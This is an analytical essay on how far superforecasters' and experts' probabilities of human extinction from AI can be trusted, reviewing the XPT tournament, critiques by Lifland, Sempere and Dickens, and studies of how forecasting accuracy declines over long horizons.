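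### Stating a probability and trusting a forecaster

Showing that a probability is worth stating doesn't show that a superforecaster's probability deserves special trust. Most of the case for explicit probabilities would apply equally if a finance minister put a number on AI extinction. The minister's budget implies a range of probabilities, colleagues could see exactly where they disagree with the minister, and later events might show that some of the minister's other forecasts were wrong, but none of this would make the minister a good judge of AI.

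Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the first claim, and they say they aren't asking forecasters to stop publishing. They deny that anyone's estimate is reliable enough to base policy on, and they separately hold that governments owe citizens reasons. Many replies to them defend the first claim, which Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept.

Some defenders move from one claim to the other without saying so. Alexander thinks it is fair to answer an argument that AI is safe by pointing out that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. He compares this to telling someone who doubts global warming that climatologists believe in it. He says the probability isn't an argument but is a sign that a knowledgeable person has arguments people should read. That is a reason to read Bengio but a weaker reason to adopt his estimate, because AI researchers, unlike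 climatologists, don't broadly agree, so the figure depends on which researcher one picks.

The Metaculus employee similarly suggests that if the site's users keep predicting the pace of AI progress correctly, they probably understand what drives it. That may be true, and results can test it, but the users could understand what drives progress and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of very capable AI. Rosenberg is more careful and lists finding accurate forecasters on AI among the field's unsolved problems.

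Stating a probability also has a drawback. Most probabilities people see, such as an insurer's, come from a grounded method, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this leads people to trust any risk estimate more when it has a number attached. If they are right, a bare figure for the risk of human extinction from AI will seem better founded than it is, even if the forecaster never claimed any authority for it.

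### What a probability should come with

Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish probability from confidence, by which they mean how sound a basis someone has for an estimate. In their example, two analysts each say that a candidate has a 50 percent chance of winning an election. One has done a rigorous study and found the race tied, while the other hasn't looked into it and has no reason to favour either side.

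Alexander gives a similar example in which a fair coin, a coin biased towards an unknown side, and an unknown process with two possible results all get a 50 percent chance. He concludes that a probability doesn't need to convey how much the speaker knows, because anyone who cares can ask. That works in conversation, but less well for a figure in a newspaper or government report, whose readers usually can't ask.

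Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts. The reliability of the evidence is how far an estimate rests on facts about the case rather than on the analyst's prior beliefs. The range of reasonable opinion is how widely sensible people could differ. Responsiveness to new information is how much the analyst expects the estimate to change with further study, given the time and money available.

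The quality of the evidence often matters a great deal in politics, although it makes no direct difference in standard decision theory, where the break-even calculation would treat both election analysts alike. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme, but they couldn't find the rest of the programme. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, therefore told President Bush that the agency had low confidence in the assessment. Bush decided not to attack, partly because his policy required an imminent threat, and partly because the reactor was years from producing material for a bomb, which left time to learn more.

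The reverse happened with bin Laden. In autumn 2010 Obama asked for more information about the compound. By spring the intelligence agencies had run out of useful ways to get it, and every week of waiting increased the chance that the occupants would leave. The agencies' evidence was weaker than it had been on al-Kibar and they disagreed more, but further delay would have gained little, and Obama ordered the raid.

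To test whether people can use these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals three invented cases, including a hostage rescue. They varied the probability by 15 percentage points, along with each of the three parts of confidence. The probability and all three parts affected people's judgments, although the effect of reliable evidence on support for acting narrowly missed statistical significance. When further study could change the analysts' estimate, people wanted to wait whether or not the analysts agreed. When further study was unlikely to change it, people were more willing to act if the analysts agreed. In a second experiment, 1,000 people without special training made political forecasts and rated their confidence in each of the three ways. They gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time. The results show that people can tell the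 parts of confidence apart and respond to them, but invented cases can't show that they make better decisions as a result.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and say that forecasts of AI extinction do badly on two of the three parts, the evidence and the range of opinion. They don't mention the third, responsiveness. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that highly speculative estimates, such as the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030, can do well on responsiveness, because more study is unlikely to change them in time to matter. The same may be true of estimates of AI extinction, since months of argument in the XPT changed few minds. Officials who wait for forecasters to agree before deciding may therefore wait a long time, though such stability doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

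Some institutions already report more than a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks its authors to rate the quality of the evidence and the extent of expert agreement separately. A well-reported forecast of human extinction from AI would include the same two ratings. It would also include a definition of the event, the date of the forecast, the policies it assumes, and what would change the forecaster's mind. If it mentioned the forecaster's record, it would list the kinds of question and the time horizons that record covers.

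Anyone citing the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would then explain that it is the chance that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and that the forecasters gave it in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, using judgment and no quantitative model of what powerful AI would do. They would add that the forecasters' records come mostly from political and economic questions that resolved within about a year.

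## Forecasters who give numbers on AI risk without relying on superforecasters

Some people accept the critics' point about track records but still give probabilities, often high ones, for AI catastrophe. They think AI lies outside the questions and time horizons on which superforecasters have been scored and found accurate. On this view, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate shouldn't reassure anyone, and people who know the subject should estimate the risk themselves.

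Some of the people who argue this way are excellent forecasters. Eli Lifland, Nuño Sempere and Misha Yagudin founded Samotsvety, a team known for its forecasting skill, and all three have written about the limits of that skill.

### From geopolitics to chess

Lifland, posting as elifland, wrote in March 2024 that effective altruists often overrate superforecasters, who are "not magic". He was commenting on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024), which announced that the funder would treat forecasting as a cause of its own. He thought that becoming a superforecaster requires some intelligence, open-mindedness and a feel for probabilities, but that only a small group of people make enough forecasts to compete for the status. He guessed that 30 to 60 percent of people working full-time on AI safety could become superforecasters if they put in the time. Nobody has tested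 that guess, which favors his own field.

Other people say superforecasters do best on questions that are short-term or resolvable. Lifland thinks it matters more how specialised and complex a question is. His range runs from geopolitics, where a well-read generalist can do well, to chess, where anyone who wants the best move should ask a chess expert. He expects experienced grantmakers to be much better than superforecasters at forecasting how a grant to an organisation will turn out. He finds it "very unclear" where long-term questions about AI belong.

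His explanation differs from that of critics who stress the long horizon. If distance in time is the main obstacle, knowing a lot about AI may not help much, because specialists can't forecast as far as 2100 either. The case for preferring specialists' estimates depends on the main obstacle being the need for specialised knowledge, which could give them a real advantage.

The chess comparison is also incomplete, because a question can require as much specialist knowledge as chess and still have no proven experts. Chess experts have proved their skill by winning games, and grantmakers see how at least some of their grants turn out, but people who study AI takeover have never seen one.

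### The missing contest between generalists and experts

When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that superforecasters seem to outperform subject experts systematically, Lifland replied that nobody had established this. He cited *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review that technicalities and Yagudin (2022) wrote for the research consultancy Arb. They were almost certain that good forecasters beat the general public and simple models, but found surprisingly few studies comparing good forecasters with experts.

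The review also corrected a popular claim that superforecasters had beaten US intelligence analysts, who had access to secrets, by 30 percent. In the study behind that claim, the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm beat the analysts. It combined forecasts from superforecasters and thousands of ordinary participants, and part of its lead came from how it combined them. When both sides used prediction markets, they did about equally well, and a plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Good Judgment later acknowledged that it had no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and corrected imprecise wording on its website.

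This removes a reason to prefer generalists without giving a reason to prefer experts. A commenter on the review pointed out that the analysts may often have forecast outside their specialities, as when an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasts the price of the rouble. The only study technicalities and Yagudin found that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts was unpublished, and the forecasters' advantage in it was about 3 percent. Yagudin and technicalities suspected that expertise could matter more in machine learning, but with only 40 percent confidence.

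Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that the best results come from combining superforecasters with experts. Lifland would similarly like AI-risk forecasts to come from as many people as possible who have both relevant expertise and a very strong record.

### Habits that win short contests

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), Sempere lists reasons why excellent forecasters are imperfectly suited to long-term questions. They improve by repeatedly making predictions and checking the results, which they can't do with questions that take decades to resolve. They may also pick up habits from short questions that help over months but hurt over decades, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think. If they can't tell where an intuition came from, they won't know when to stop trusting it. Sempere adds that they learned to forecast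 in a period of comparative technological stagnation, and likens them to startups that adapted to low interest rates.

Like Tetlock and colleagues, he worries that predicting no change "might do well, until it doesn't". Suppose that each year brings a 2 percent chance of a pandemic, and that one forecaster says 2 percent every year while another says zero. The second gets the better score in every year without a pandemic, and the chance of ten such years in a row is 82 percent (0.98¹⁰). Anyone choosing between them on a ten-year record would probably pick the wrong one. On the Brier score, a single pandemic would cancel the second forecaster's lead from 99 quiet years, but the correction would come too late to help.

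Base rates can mislead in a similar way when a trend is accelerating. If AI can do 1 percent of the tasks in some job and that share doubles every six months, AI will master the whole job in the fortieth month. A forecaster who is asked every month whether it will happen that month, and who says no because it has never happened before, will be right 39 times and wrong the fortieth. A forecaster who is asked at the start whether it will happen within four years, and who says no for the same reason, will be wrong on that first forecast.

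Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who wrote about his time in the XPT, thought many of his colleagues had reasoned from a base rate of this kind. Someone who follows AI through headlines sees 75 years of hype, with human-level AI always predicted to be about 30 years away. McCluskey believes the field has since gone from overstating its progress to understating it, which is unusual for an industry.

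People who extrapolate a trend can forecast too low if growth speeds up. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of them worried about AI. Many assumed that the leading AI companies' revenue would double or triple in a year. It grew about 4.8-fold, to an annual rate of $30.4 billion, while the median forecast was $16 billion. But expecting everything to accelerate would also have been a poor rule. The same group expected scores on a well-known programming test to reach 88 percent, but the actual figure was about 81, and they overestimated public concern about technology roughly threefold.

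The choice of reference class matters here too. Someone who thinks superintelligent AI would be more like a new and more capable species than a new technology will look at the animals that humans have driven to extinction. Skill at looking up frequencies isn't enough to make that choice, because it requires an argument about AI.

Superforecasters' opinions may still have some value. In the LessWrong discussion *Are very low p doom estimates epistemically justifiable*, one participant argues that ignoring them altogether would make sense only if practice made people worse at long-range forecasting, which seems implausible. The participant would defer to superforecasters less, and a little less again because of habits like the ones Sempere describes. Practice could do harm through those habits, but nobody has measured whether the harm outweighs the benefits.

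### Dickens's preference for his own estimate

For most questions about the future, Michael Dickens looks up the combined forecast on Metaculus or Manifold and more or less believes it. He wanted to do the same for existential risks, but found that the published figures differed too much.

Metaculus forecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.3 percent. A separate series of questions implied a 12.16 percent chance that the population would fall by more than 95 percent, or 3.66 percent by the site's other method of combining forecasts. The XPT's experts and superforecasters differed by about a factor of ten at the end of the tournament. A 2023 survey of AI experts also looked incoherent. Its median dates were 2047 for AI that matches humans at every task and 2116 for AI that can fully automate human work. Its estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was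 also higher for loss of control of AI than for AI advances in general, although the second category includes the first.

Dickens concluded that he trusted his own estimates more than any of these aggregates, and gave a 50 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

The Metaculus figures may conflict less than they seem. If 95 percent of people died, about 400 million would survive, so 0.3 percent for extinction and 12.16 percent for such a collapse are compatible if only about one collapse in forty ends in extinction. The survey results are harder to defend. Incoherent aggregates are a reason to distrust aggregates, but they don't make 50 percent more likely to be right. Dickens himself called his numbers "poorly-thought-out, weakly-endorsed". Someone who has studied the arguments can reasonably go with their own judgment, but that gives other people no reason to adopt it.

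### Experts who chose the subject

AI experts have often been wrong about AI. Malcolm Murray, a superforecaster and AI-risk specialist profiled by Good Judgment, recalls that researchers in the 1950s expected to achieve general intelligence in a summer. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's leading scientists, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do their work within five years. Murray contrasts such predictions with the superforecasters' method of starting from a base rate and asking what might shift it.

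Both of those experts expected too much. Sempere's example of the opposite error is that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of the main groups warning about superintelligence, failed to foresee the rise of large language models.

It's also hard to say who the experts are. Lifland ranks most surveys of AI researchers below superforecasters, so he doesn't think working in AI is enough to make someone an expert on its risks. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, Josh Rosenberg says he has been somewhat surprised by how few experts in AI companies and AI policy expect effects as dramatic as the AI safety community does. The remaining candidates are mainly people who have spent years thinking about AI risk, many of whom took up the subject because it worried them.

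The respondents in Epoch AI's review selected themselves. They came mostly through a newsletter about AI and its promotion on social media, and three-quarters of them saw more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Their self-selection doesn't show that they are wrong, since they may have become worried by learning about AI, but it makes their agreement with one another weak evidence.

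### How much of the question is politics

Superforecasters' defenders can also use Lifland's range to argue against him. To wipe out humanity, a rogue AI would probably have to win some kind of struggle against governments and armed forces. Software engineers have no special knowledge of how states behave in a crisis, and superforecasters have practised forecasting politics more than any other subject.

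The reviews of Joseph Carlsmith's report partly support this. Much of the gap between the superforecasters' estimates and Carlsmith's came from one premise, that the damage would grow until humanity lost control. Whether that happens depends heavily on how governments and companies react, which makes it more like a geopolitical question. But it also depends on what a very capable AI could do to stop them, and no past crisis included an opponent of that kind.

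Lifland's team had to make political forecasts too. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview about *AI 2027*, he describes the scenario's plot, in which China steals an American company's model, a committee votes on whether to slow down, and the two countries strike a deal. The team tried to write an ending in which a longer slowdown gave researchers time to make AI safe, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. Experienced political forecasters would have been useful critics of that judgment, even if they knew little about AI.

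### What an untested estimate can rest on

A forecast with no track record or tested model behind it rests only on its argument. *AI 2027* is an example, though its numbers concern when powerful AI will arrive, not how likely it is to kill everyone. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario used 2027 because that was Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but the authors still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, and changing it would have taken a lot of rewriting. They didn't get the year from their published timelines model, which was mainly a way to explain their reasoning.

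A critic who writes as titotal then criticized the model in detail, saying it had "very little empirical validation". Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that more validation would be welcome but said it wasn't feasible yet for all the factors that mattered. He called the model the "least bad" one available.

The dispute was partly about how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing. Under exponential growth, that length doubles at regular intervals. Lifland's team had put a 45 percent chance on faster growth, with each doubling taking less time than the last, even before counting the help AI gives to AI research. Lifland said that readers who are very confident this won't happen should think "superhuman coders" by the end of 2027 significantly less likely, but still more than 10 percent likely if they accept the rest of the model. titotal also found several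 mistakes, for which the team paid a $500 bounty. Lifland first wrote that the critique wouldn't move the team's overall median much, but later added that the resulting changes might move it significantly.

An estimate of this kind deserves weight because readers can find the assumption it depends on, reject it and see how the estimate changes. Dickens's 50 percent didn't let readers do this. Still, "least bad" is a low standard, because the best of a few published models can be too unreliable to act on. Readers who can't judge the argument learn from the number only that some informed people are worried.

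The same applies to low estimates. A commenter on Rosenberg's post says superforecasters are getting "the wrong object-level answer" on extinction risk and calls their figure ludicrous. The lack of a relevant record means their figure is untested, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

### When the credential helps their side

Lifland wrote in 2024 that it "feels slimy" to him when people call superforecasters' probabilities more credible because they are "backed by science". A year later, Astral Codex Ten called him a superforecaster when introducing *AI 2027*, and his own organisation advertised his leaderboard rank. A commenter on *Ben Stewart's Quick takes* also used the credential, citing the views of "superforecaster Eli Lifland" to explain some of their doubts about long-range superforecasting.

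Sempere is more consistent. He describes a "Faustian bargain" in which someone collects short-term and long-term forecasts about AI, waits for the short-term ones to resolve, and then gives the most accurate forecasters more say on the long-term ones. He warns that short-term success doesn't guarantee long-term success, but he thinks the bargain may still appeal to people who consider alternatives such as deferring to prominent intellectuals worse. He also warns that the answer depends on which good forecasters someone asks, since his own team, Samotsvety, expected more from AI than the XPT's superforecasters did.

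The AI Futures Project reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three of its staff placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed. These ranks are better credentials for forecasting AI than ranks on a geopolitical leaderboard, because the questions were about AI. The post also lists the questions on which each of the three did worst. But it names only staff who agreed to share their results, and Lifland kept his own rank anonymous because he had chosen the scoring method and decided how questions resolved.

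The post adds that the group's median date of 2030 for human-level AI would "naively" seem on track, since the group was about right on benchmarks. It then reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later.

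## Does forecasting skill survive horizons of ten years or more?

Whether a good forecasting record should count towards AI-risk estimates for 2070 or 2100 depends partly on how quickly accuracy declines over longer horizons. Researchers have measured this for horizons from a few months to 25 years. There is less data for the longer horizons, and the people who made the 25-year forecasts weren't superforecasters.

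### The first year

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reproduces a chart from an unpublished report that the Good Judgment Project sent IARPA after its fourth year. The chart tracks accuracy on yes-or-no questions from the project's second year to its fourth, using a measure of discrimination called AUC. AUC is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

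About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did substantially better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Just before closing, both groups were almost always right. In the notes to the review on Open Philanthropy's website, Muehlhauser wrote that nobody can know how superforecasters would have done on questions with much longer horizons, but that these results are at least compatible with their accuracy declining "fairly slowly".

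Readers in the LessWrong discussion *How feasible is long range forecasting* objected to treating the chart as evidence of a general rate of decay. One reader with years of experience trading in prediction markets pointed out that the slope depends on the questions. The line would have been high and flat if the project had asked whether the Sun would still exist in ten years, and low and flat if it had asked about coin flips.

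Another reader noted that questions with a deadline get easier as time passes, even if the forecaster learns nothing. Suppose a region has a 0.1 percent chance of a large earthquake each day. A year before the deadline, the best possible forecast is 31 percent. With 30 days left and no earthquake so far, it is 3 percent. The later forecast will usually score better because less time remains for an earthquake to happen, even though the forecaster is no better at predicting earthquakes.

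This effect makes long-range forecasting look worse than it is, so it can't explain why superforecasters did as well at 375 days as at 125. A change in the mix of questions might explain it. Most of the project's questions closed in well under a year, so the scores at 375 days probably come from a small number of unusually long ones. If those were also easier, superforecasters could have been less accurate further ahead on each question without the chart showing a drop.

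### Three to five years

For longer horizons, the next evidence is *Expert Political Judgment*, the 2005 book behind the claim that expert accuracy declines toward chance within five years. Tetlock reported separate scores for short-term forecasts, which looked one or two years ahead, and long-term ones, which mostly looked three to five. He also explained how to convert the scores into more familiar quantities:

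| | Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

Calibration, shown in the left column, hardly changed with the horizon. Discrimination, shown in the right column, fell by about a fifth for experts and less than a tenth for non-experts, the modest drop that surprised Muehlhauser.

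The drop in accuracy is small partly because accuracy was already low at short horizons. Even one or two years ahead, experts predicted only about a sixth of the variation in outcomes. These scores don't show how much accuracy would drop for forecasters who start out much better, as superforecasters do.

Few scored results exist for superforecasters' predictions more than a year ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall on 38 XPT questions that resolved by mid-2025, nearly three years after the tournament.

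### Why old predictions teach so little

A new experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years, so Muehlhauser looked for predictions made decades earlier. He hoped to learn how far Open Philanthropy could rely on long-range forecasts in its grantmaking. His main finding was that old predictions are hard to learn from.

Some forecasts were clear enough to check, such as a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. Many were as vague as the 1964 prediction of "reliable" weather forecasts. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources had figures only for other years.

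Most forecasters also left out how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Muehlhauser seldom found a simple rival method to compare their forecasts with, so he couldn't tell whether accuracy reflected skill or easy questions. As far as he could discover, nobody involved in the best-known exercises had later checked the forecasts, which gave the forecasters little reason to try hard. Where one method seemed to beat another, the studies could rarely show why.

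Muehlhauser then commissioned a study of more than 400 long-range forecasts, chosen from documents whose authors seemed serious and well informed. The researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which created a new problem. In 1975, for example, a forecaster described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The description was correct for 1985, but the stations already had those antennas in 1972, so the researchers marked the forecast as 13 years off. Muehlhauser advised readers not to draw major conclusions from the results.

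A reader of Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy pointed him to an older study of American predictions about technology from 1890 to 1940. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to coming true. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field didn't help at all. People also did worse at predicting a technology's effects on society than at predicting the technology itself, and a forecast of extinction from AI depends on both. But Muehlhauser replied that the study had several of the problems he had listed, so its findings are weak evidence.

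By March 2022, Muehlhauser's employer, Open Philanthropy, had made 2,850 probability forecasts about its own grants. Those it could score had an average Brier score of 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent, and accuracy had no clear relationship with the horizon. However, staff chose which questions to ask, and only 13 percent of the forecasts had horizons of four years or more.

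### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

Muehlhauser expected better evidence once Tetlock's oldest forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues scored two sets of them. Thirteen people estimated in 1988 how likely each of 21 countries was to become a declared nuclear power, with at least one test explosion as proof. Thirty-four people did the same in 1997 for a slightly different list of 21. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country would lose territory to secession or have its borders changed by force or negotiation. Everyone gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

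The researchers counted people as experts if they had made the subject a large part of their careers or, in 1997, had written about it. That gave them 15 proliferation experts across the two years and 9 border experts. The rest were well-educated generalists. As a benchmark, they calculated the score of someone who knew in advance how often change would occur but not where. No real forecaster could have known that in 1988 or 1997, so the benchmark is hard to beat.

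| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Benchmark's Brier score | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

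Over all three horizons, proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and non-experts 0.057, a lead for the experts of 0.4 standard deviations (d = 0.40). Nearly all of that lead came from better discrimination. On the 25-year questions, experts gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9 percent to the others, while non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent.

Experts raised false alarms less often than non-experts, although Tetlock and his co-authors had suspected that specialists would be prone to them, since a frightening world makes their subject more important. When experts gave a country a probability above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts.

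Expertise made no measurable difference on borders, where the experts' error averaged 0.097 and the non-experts' 0.092. Error also grew 2.5 times as fast with the horizon as it did for nuclear weapons. Error naturally rises as more of the events happen, but that doesn't explain the difference in growth, because the benchmark's error rose by 0.08 between 5 and 25 years on both subjects. Over the same span, error rose by only 0.03 for the proliferation experts and by 0.09 for everyone forecasting borders. At 25 years, the proliferation experts' error was still about half the benchmark's, while the border forecasters' was almost nine-tenths of it.

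The proliferation experts seem to have relied on a few well-understood causes. Tetlock and colleagues think four questions might reproduce most of the experts' judgments: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it thinks its survival is at stake, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, military strikes or aid could persuade it to stop. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

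### How much of this was really long-range

The 25-year questions were about whether something would happen at any time within 25 years, so an event in the first year counted as much as one in the last. This matters for the nuclear questions, which had only five positive outcomes at 25 years. Pakistan and North Korea each accounted for two, one in the 1988 group and one in the 1997 group, and India accounted for one. Pakistan's tests came one year after the 1997 group was asked.

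Only one of the five outcomes, North Korea's 2006 test, came more than ten years after the forecast. Thirteen people, four of them experts, forecast it in 1988. The study therefore provides almost no evidence on whether anyone can foresee a specific change 11 to 25 years away. It provides more evidence on predicting which countries will stay as they are, since 37 of the 42 candidates had still not declared and tested a weapon after 25 years. The border forecasts provide slightly more evidence on changes over ten years away, because four of the nine border changes came after the tenth year, and the forecasts did much worse at 25 years than at 10.

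The reported significance of the proliferation experts' lead (p < .001) is also overstated, because the calculation treats 126 combinations of candidate and horizon as separate cases, though the three horizons overlap and many candidates appear in both years.

The experts' lead does not seem to depend much on luck. The researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon, the one alternative that they and their colleagues found reasonably plausible, and the lead grew slightly, to d = 0.43. It shrank only to 0.36 when they also assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had joined an arms race. Experts still did better when the researchers counted only the countries that attracted real concern, leaving out easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil. However, Tetlock and his co-authors concede that any predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period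 of history".

The answer scale is the biggest obstacle to applying the results to extinction. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round probabilities below 5 percent down to zero. As a result, 65 percent of answers were zero. On that scale, the XPT superforecasters' 0.38 percent for AI extinction and the experts' 3 percent would both have been rounded to zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can tell such small probabilities apart, which is the ability in dispute.

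### The nuclear-war question

The 34 participants in 1997 also forecast whether a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. This was the closest Tetlock's early work came to a question about extinction. The proliferation experts had the better record on the spread of nuclear weapons, so their answers offer a small test of whether a good record helps with such a question.

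To compare answers across horizons, one needs a way to add up risk over time. If the chance of an event in one period is f, and the periods are independent of one another, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war compounds to 63.4 percent over a century. Adding up the yearly figures would give 100 percent, which is too high.

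The next table sets each group's average answers beside what the formula gives if its ten-year answer also holds for every later decade.

| Horizon | Experts' answer | Experts' ten-year figure compounded | Non-experts' answer | Non-experts' ten-year figure compounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
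| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts gave lower probabilities of nuclear war at 10 and 25 years, and they scored better because no nuclear war followed. Only the ten-year difference is statistically significant. At 50 and 100 years the two groups gave almost the same answers. Both put the risk of nuclear war by 2097 at around 40 percent, so knowing which group had forecast better doesn't help estimate that risk.

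The agreement may be partly accidental. If the non-experts had compounded their own ten-year figure, they would have reached 75 percent for the century, 35 points above the experts. Instead they raised their estimate much more slowly than the compounding formula requires, and so ended up close to the experts. The calculation is rough, because a group's average needn't compound the way one person's forecasts should. An expert average of 5 percent on a scale with 10-point steps could mean that half the experts answered zero and half answered 10 percent, and an estimate of zero stays at zero over any number of decades. But most people who started at 10 percent or more also raised their estimates too slowly on the study's other questions, and the proliferation experts came closest to the formula.

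Forecasters' general views of deterrence predicted their answers much better than expertise did. Those who thought deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities of war. This correlation rose from 0.55 for 10-year forecasts to 0.77 for 100-year forecasts, where views of deterrence account for about 59 percent of the variation. Experts and non-experts held the same mix of views, so expertise didn't resolve the disagreement about deterrence. Estimates of extinction from AI may likewise depend mostly on a forecaster's general view of how controllable advanced AI will be.

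A track record couldn't help in the nuclear case because the groups agreed, so that result doesn't prove that a track record can never help at such long horizons. In the XPT, superforecasters and AI experts still differed by about a factor of ten, so it would be very useful to know whose skill lasts to 2100, but nobody has the data to tell.

The compounding formula doesn't solve the problem for AI either, because it works only if the risk is the same in every period, and forecasters of AI catastrophe usually expect it to change. At launch, the forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 on AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, implied a yearly risk of a little over 0.1 percent until 2030, nearly 0.3 percent from 2030 to 2050, and about 0.14 percent afterwards. If that is roughly right, a few years without a catastrophe before 2030 would be little evidence about the risk over the following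 two decades.

### Thousands of forecasts on public websites

Forecasting websites have far more data than Tetlock's small groups, though little of it reaches beyond a few years. Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a site where hobbyists record and judge their own forecasts. Accuracy appeared to improve at longer horizons, with the average Brier score falling from 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead to 0.140 for those more than five years ahead. On Metaculus, accuracy got slightly worse, with the score rising from 0.151 for forecasts under a year to 0.169 for the group with the longest horizons.

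*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous niplav, uses data from forecasting sites to compare accuracy within and between questions. On the same question, forecasts made closer to the resolution date were generally more accurate. Between questions, forecasts were no less accurate on those with longer horizons, and on PredictionBook they were slightly more accurate. The second result is probably due to people asking different questions about the distant future, many of them easy, rather than to an ability to predict five years ahead better than five months.

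niplav also tried to calculate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing. Using all the forecasts together, the answer was 18 years for PredictionBook and 3.6 years for Metaculus with one type of curve, and 75 days and one day with another. Fitting the first type of curve to each question separately and averaging the results gave about 10²¹ years for PredictionBook, many times the age of the universe. With a range like that, the data can't support any particular cut-off, including the popular one of five years.

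Larger question sets have not yet provided much evidence about long horizons. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023) covers 1,374 resolved questions and reports a correlation of 0.01 between a question's length and its Brier score, which is indistinguishable from zero. Only eight Metaculus questions had a scorable forecast from five years before resolution. The site has many questions that run for decades, so that number should grow, but slowly.

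Dillon found that events on both sites happened less often than people forecast, and that the gap grew with the horizon. The simple corrections he estimated for PredictionBook's more active users lower a 50 percent forecast to about 45 percent if the question resolves within a year, and to about 32 percent if it takes more than five years.

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) offers a possible reason, also using Metaculus data. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline settles early if it happens, but a "no" usually has to wait for the deadline. Forecasters who prefer quick rewards therefore have a reason to lean towards "yes", and more so the longer the wait. According to the paper, this could inflate estimates of many kinds of risk. The data are observational, and half of the forecasts had horizons of less than 118 days.

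Impatience for a reward gives forecasters no reason to lean towards "yes" on AI extinction, since nobody collects a reward after human extinction. It is therefore no reason to think that those estimates are too high. Dillon's correction doesn't work for small probabilities either, because for horizons over five years it turns any forecast below about 13 percent into a negative number. He advised treating the formulas cautiously. Overprediction also isn't universal. Tetlock's forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons but underestimated how often borders would change.

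### How fast accuracy fades, and on which questions

Tetlock and colleagues did extend their own results beyond 25 years. They fitted a curve on which the Brier score starts at zero, when the forecaster can see the present, and rises towards 1:

Brier score after t years = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/α)^(−β)).

Here α is the number of years the score takes to reach 0.5, and β controls the shape of the rise. On this projection, even at a horizon of 100 years, the proliferation experts would comfortably beat a forecaster who always says 50 percent. The border forecasters would do no better than that forecaster at horizons just beyond 50 years.

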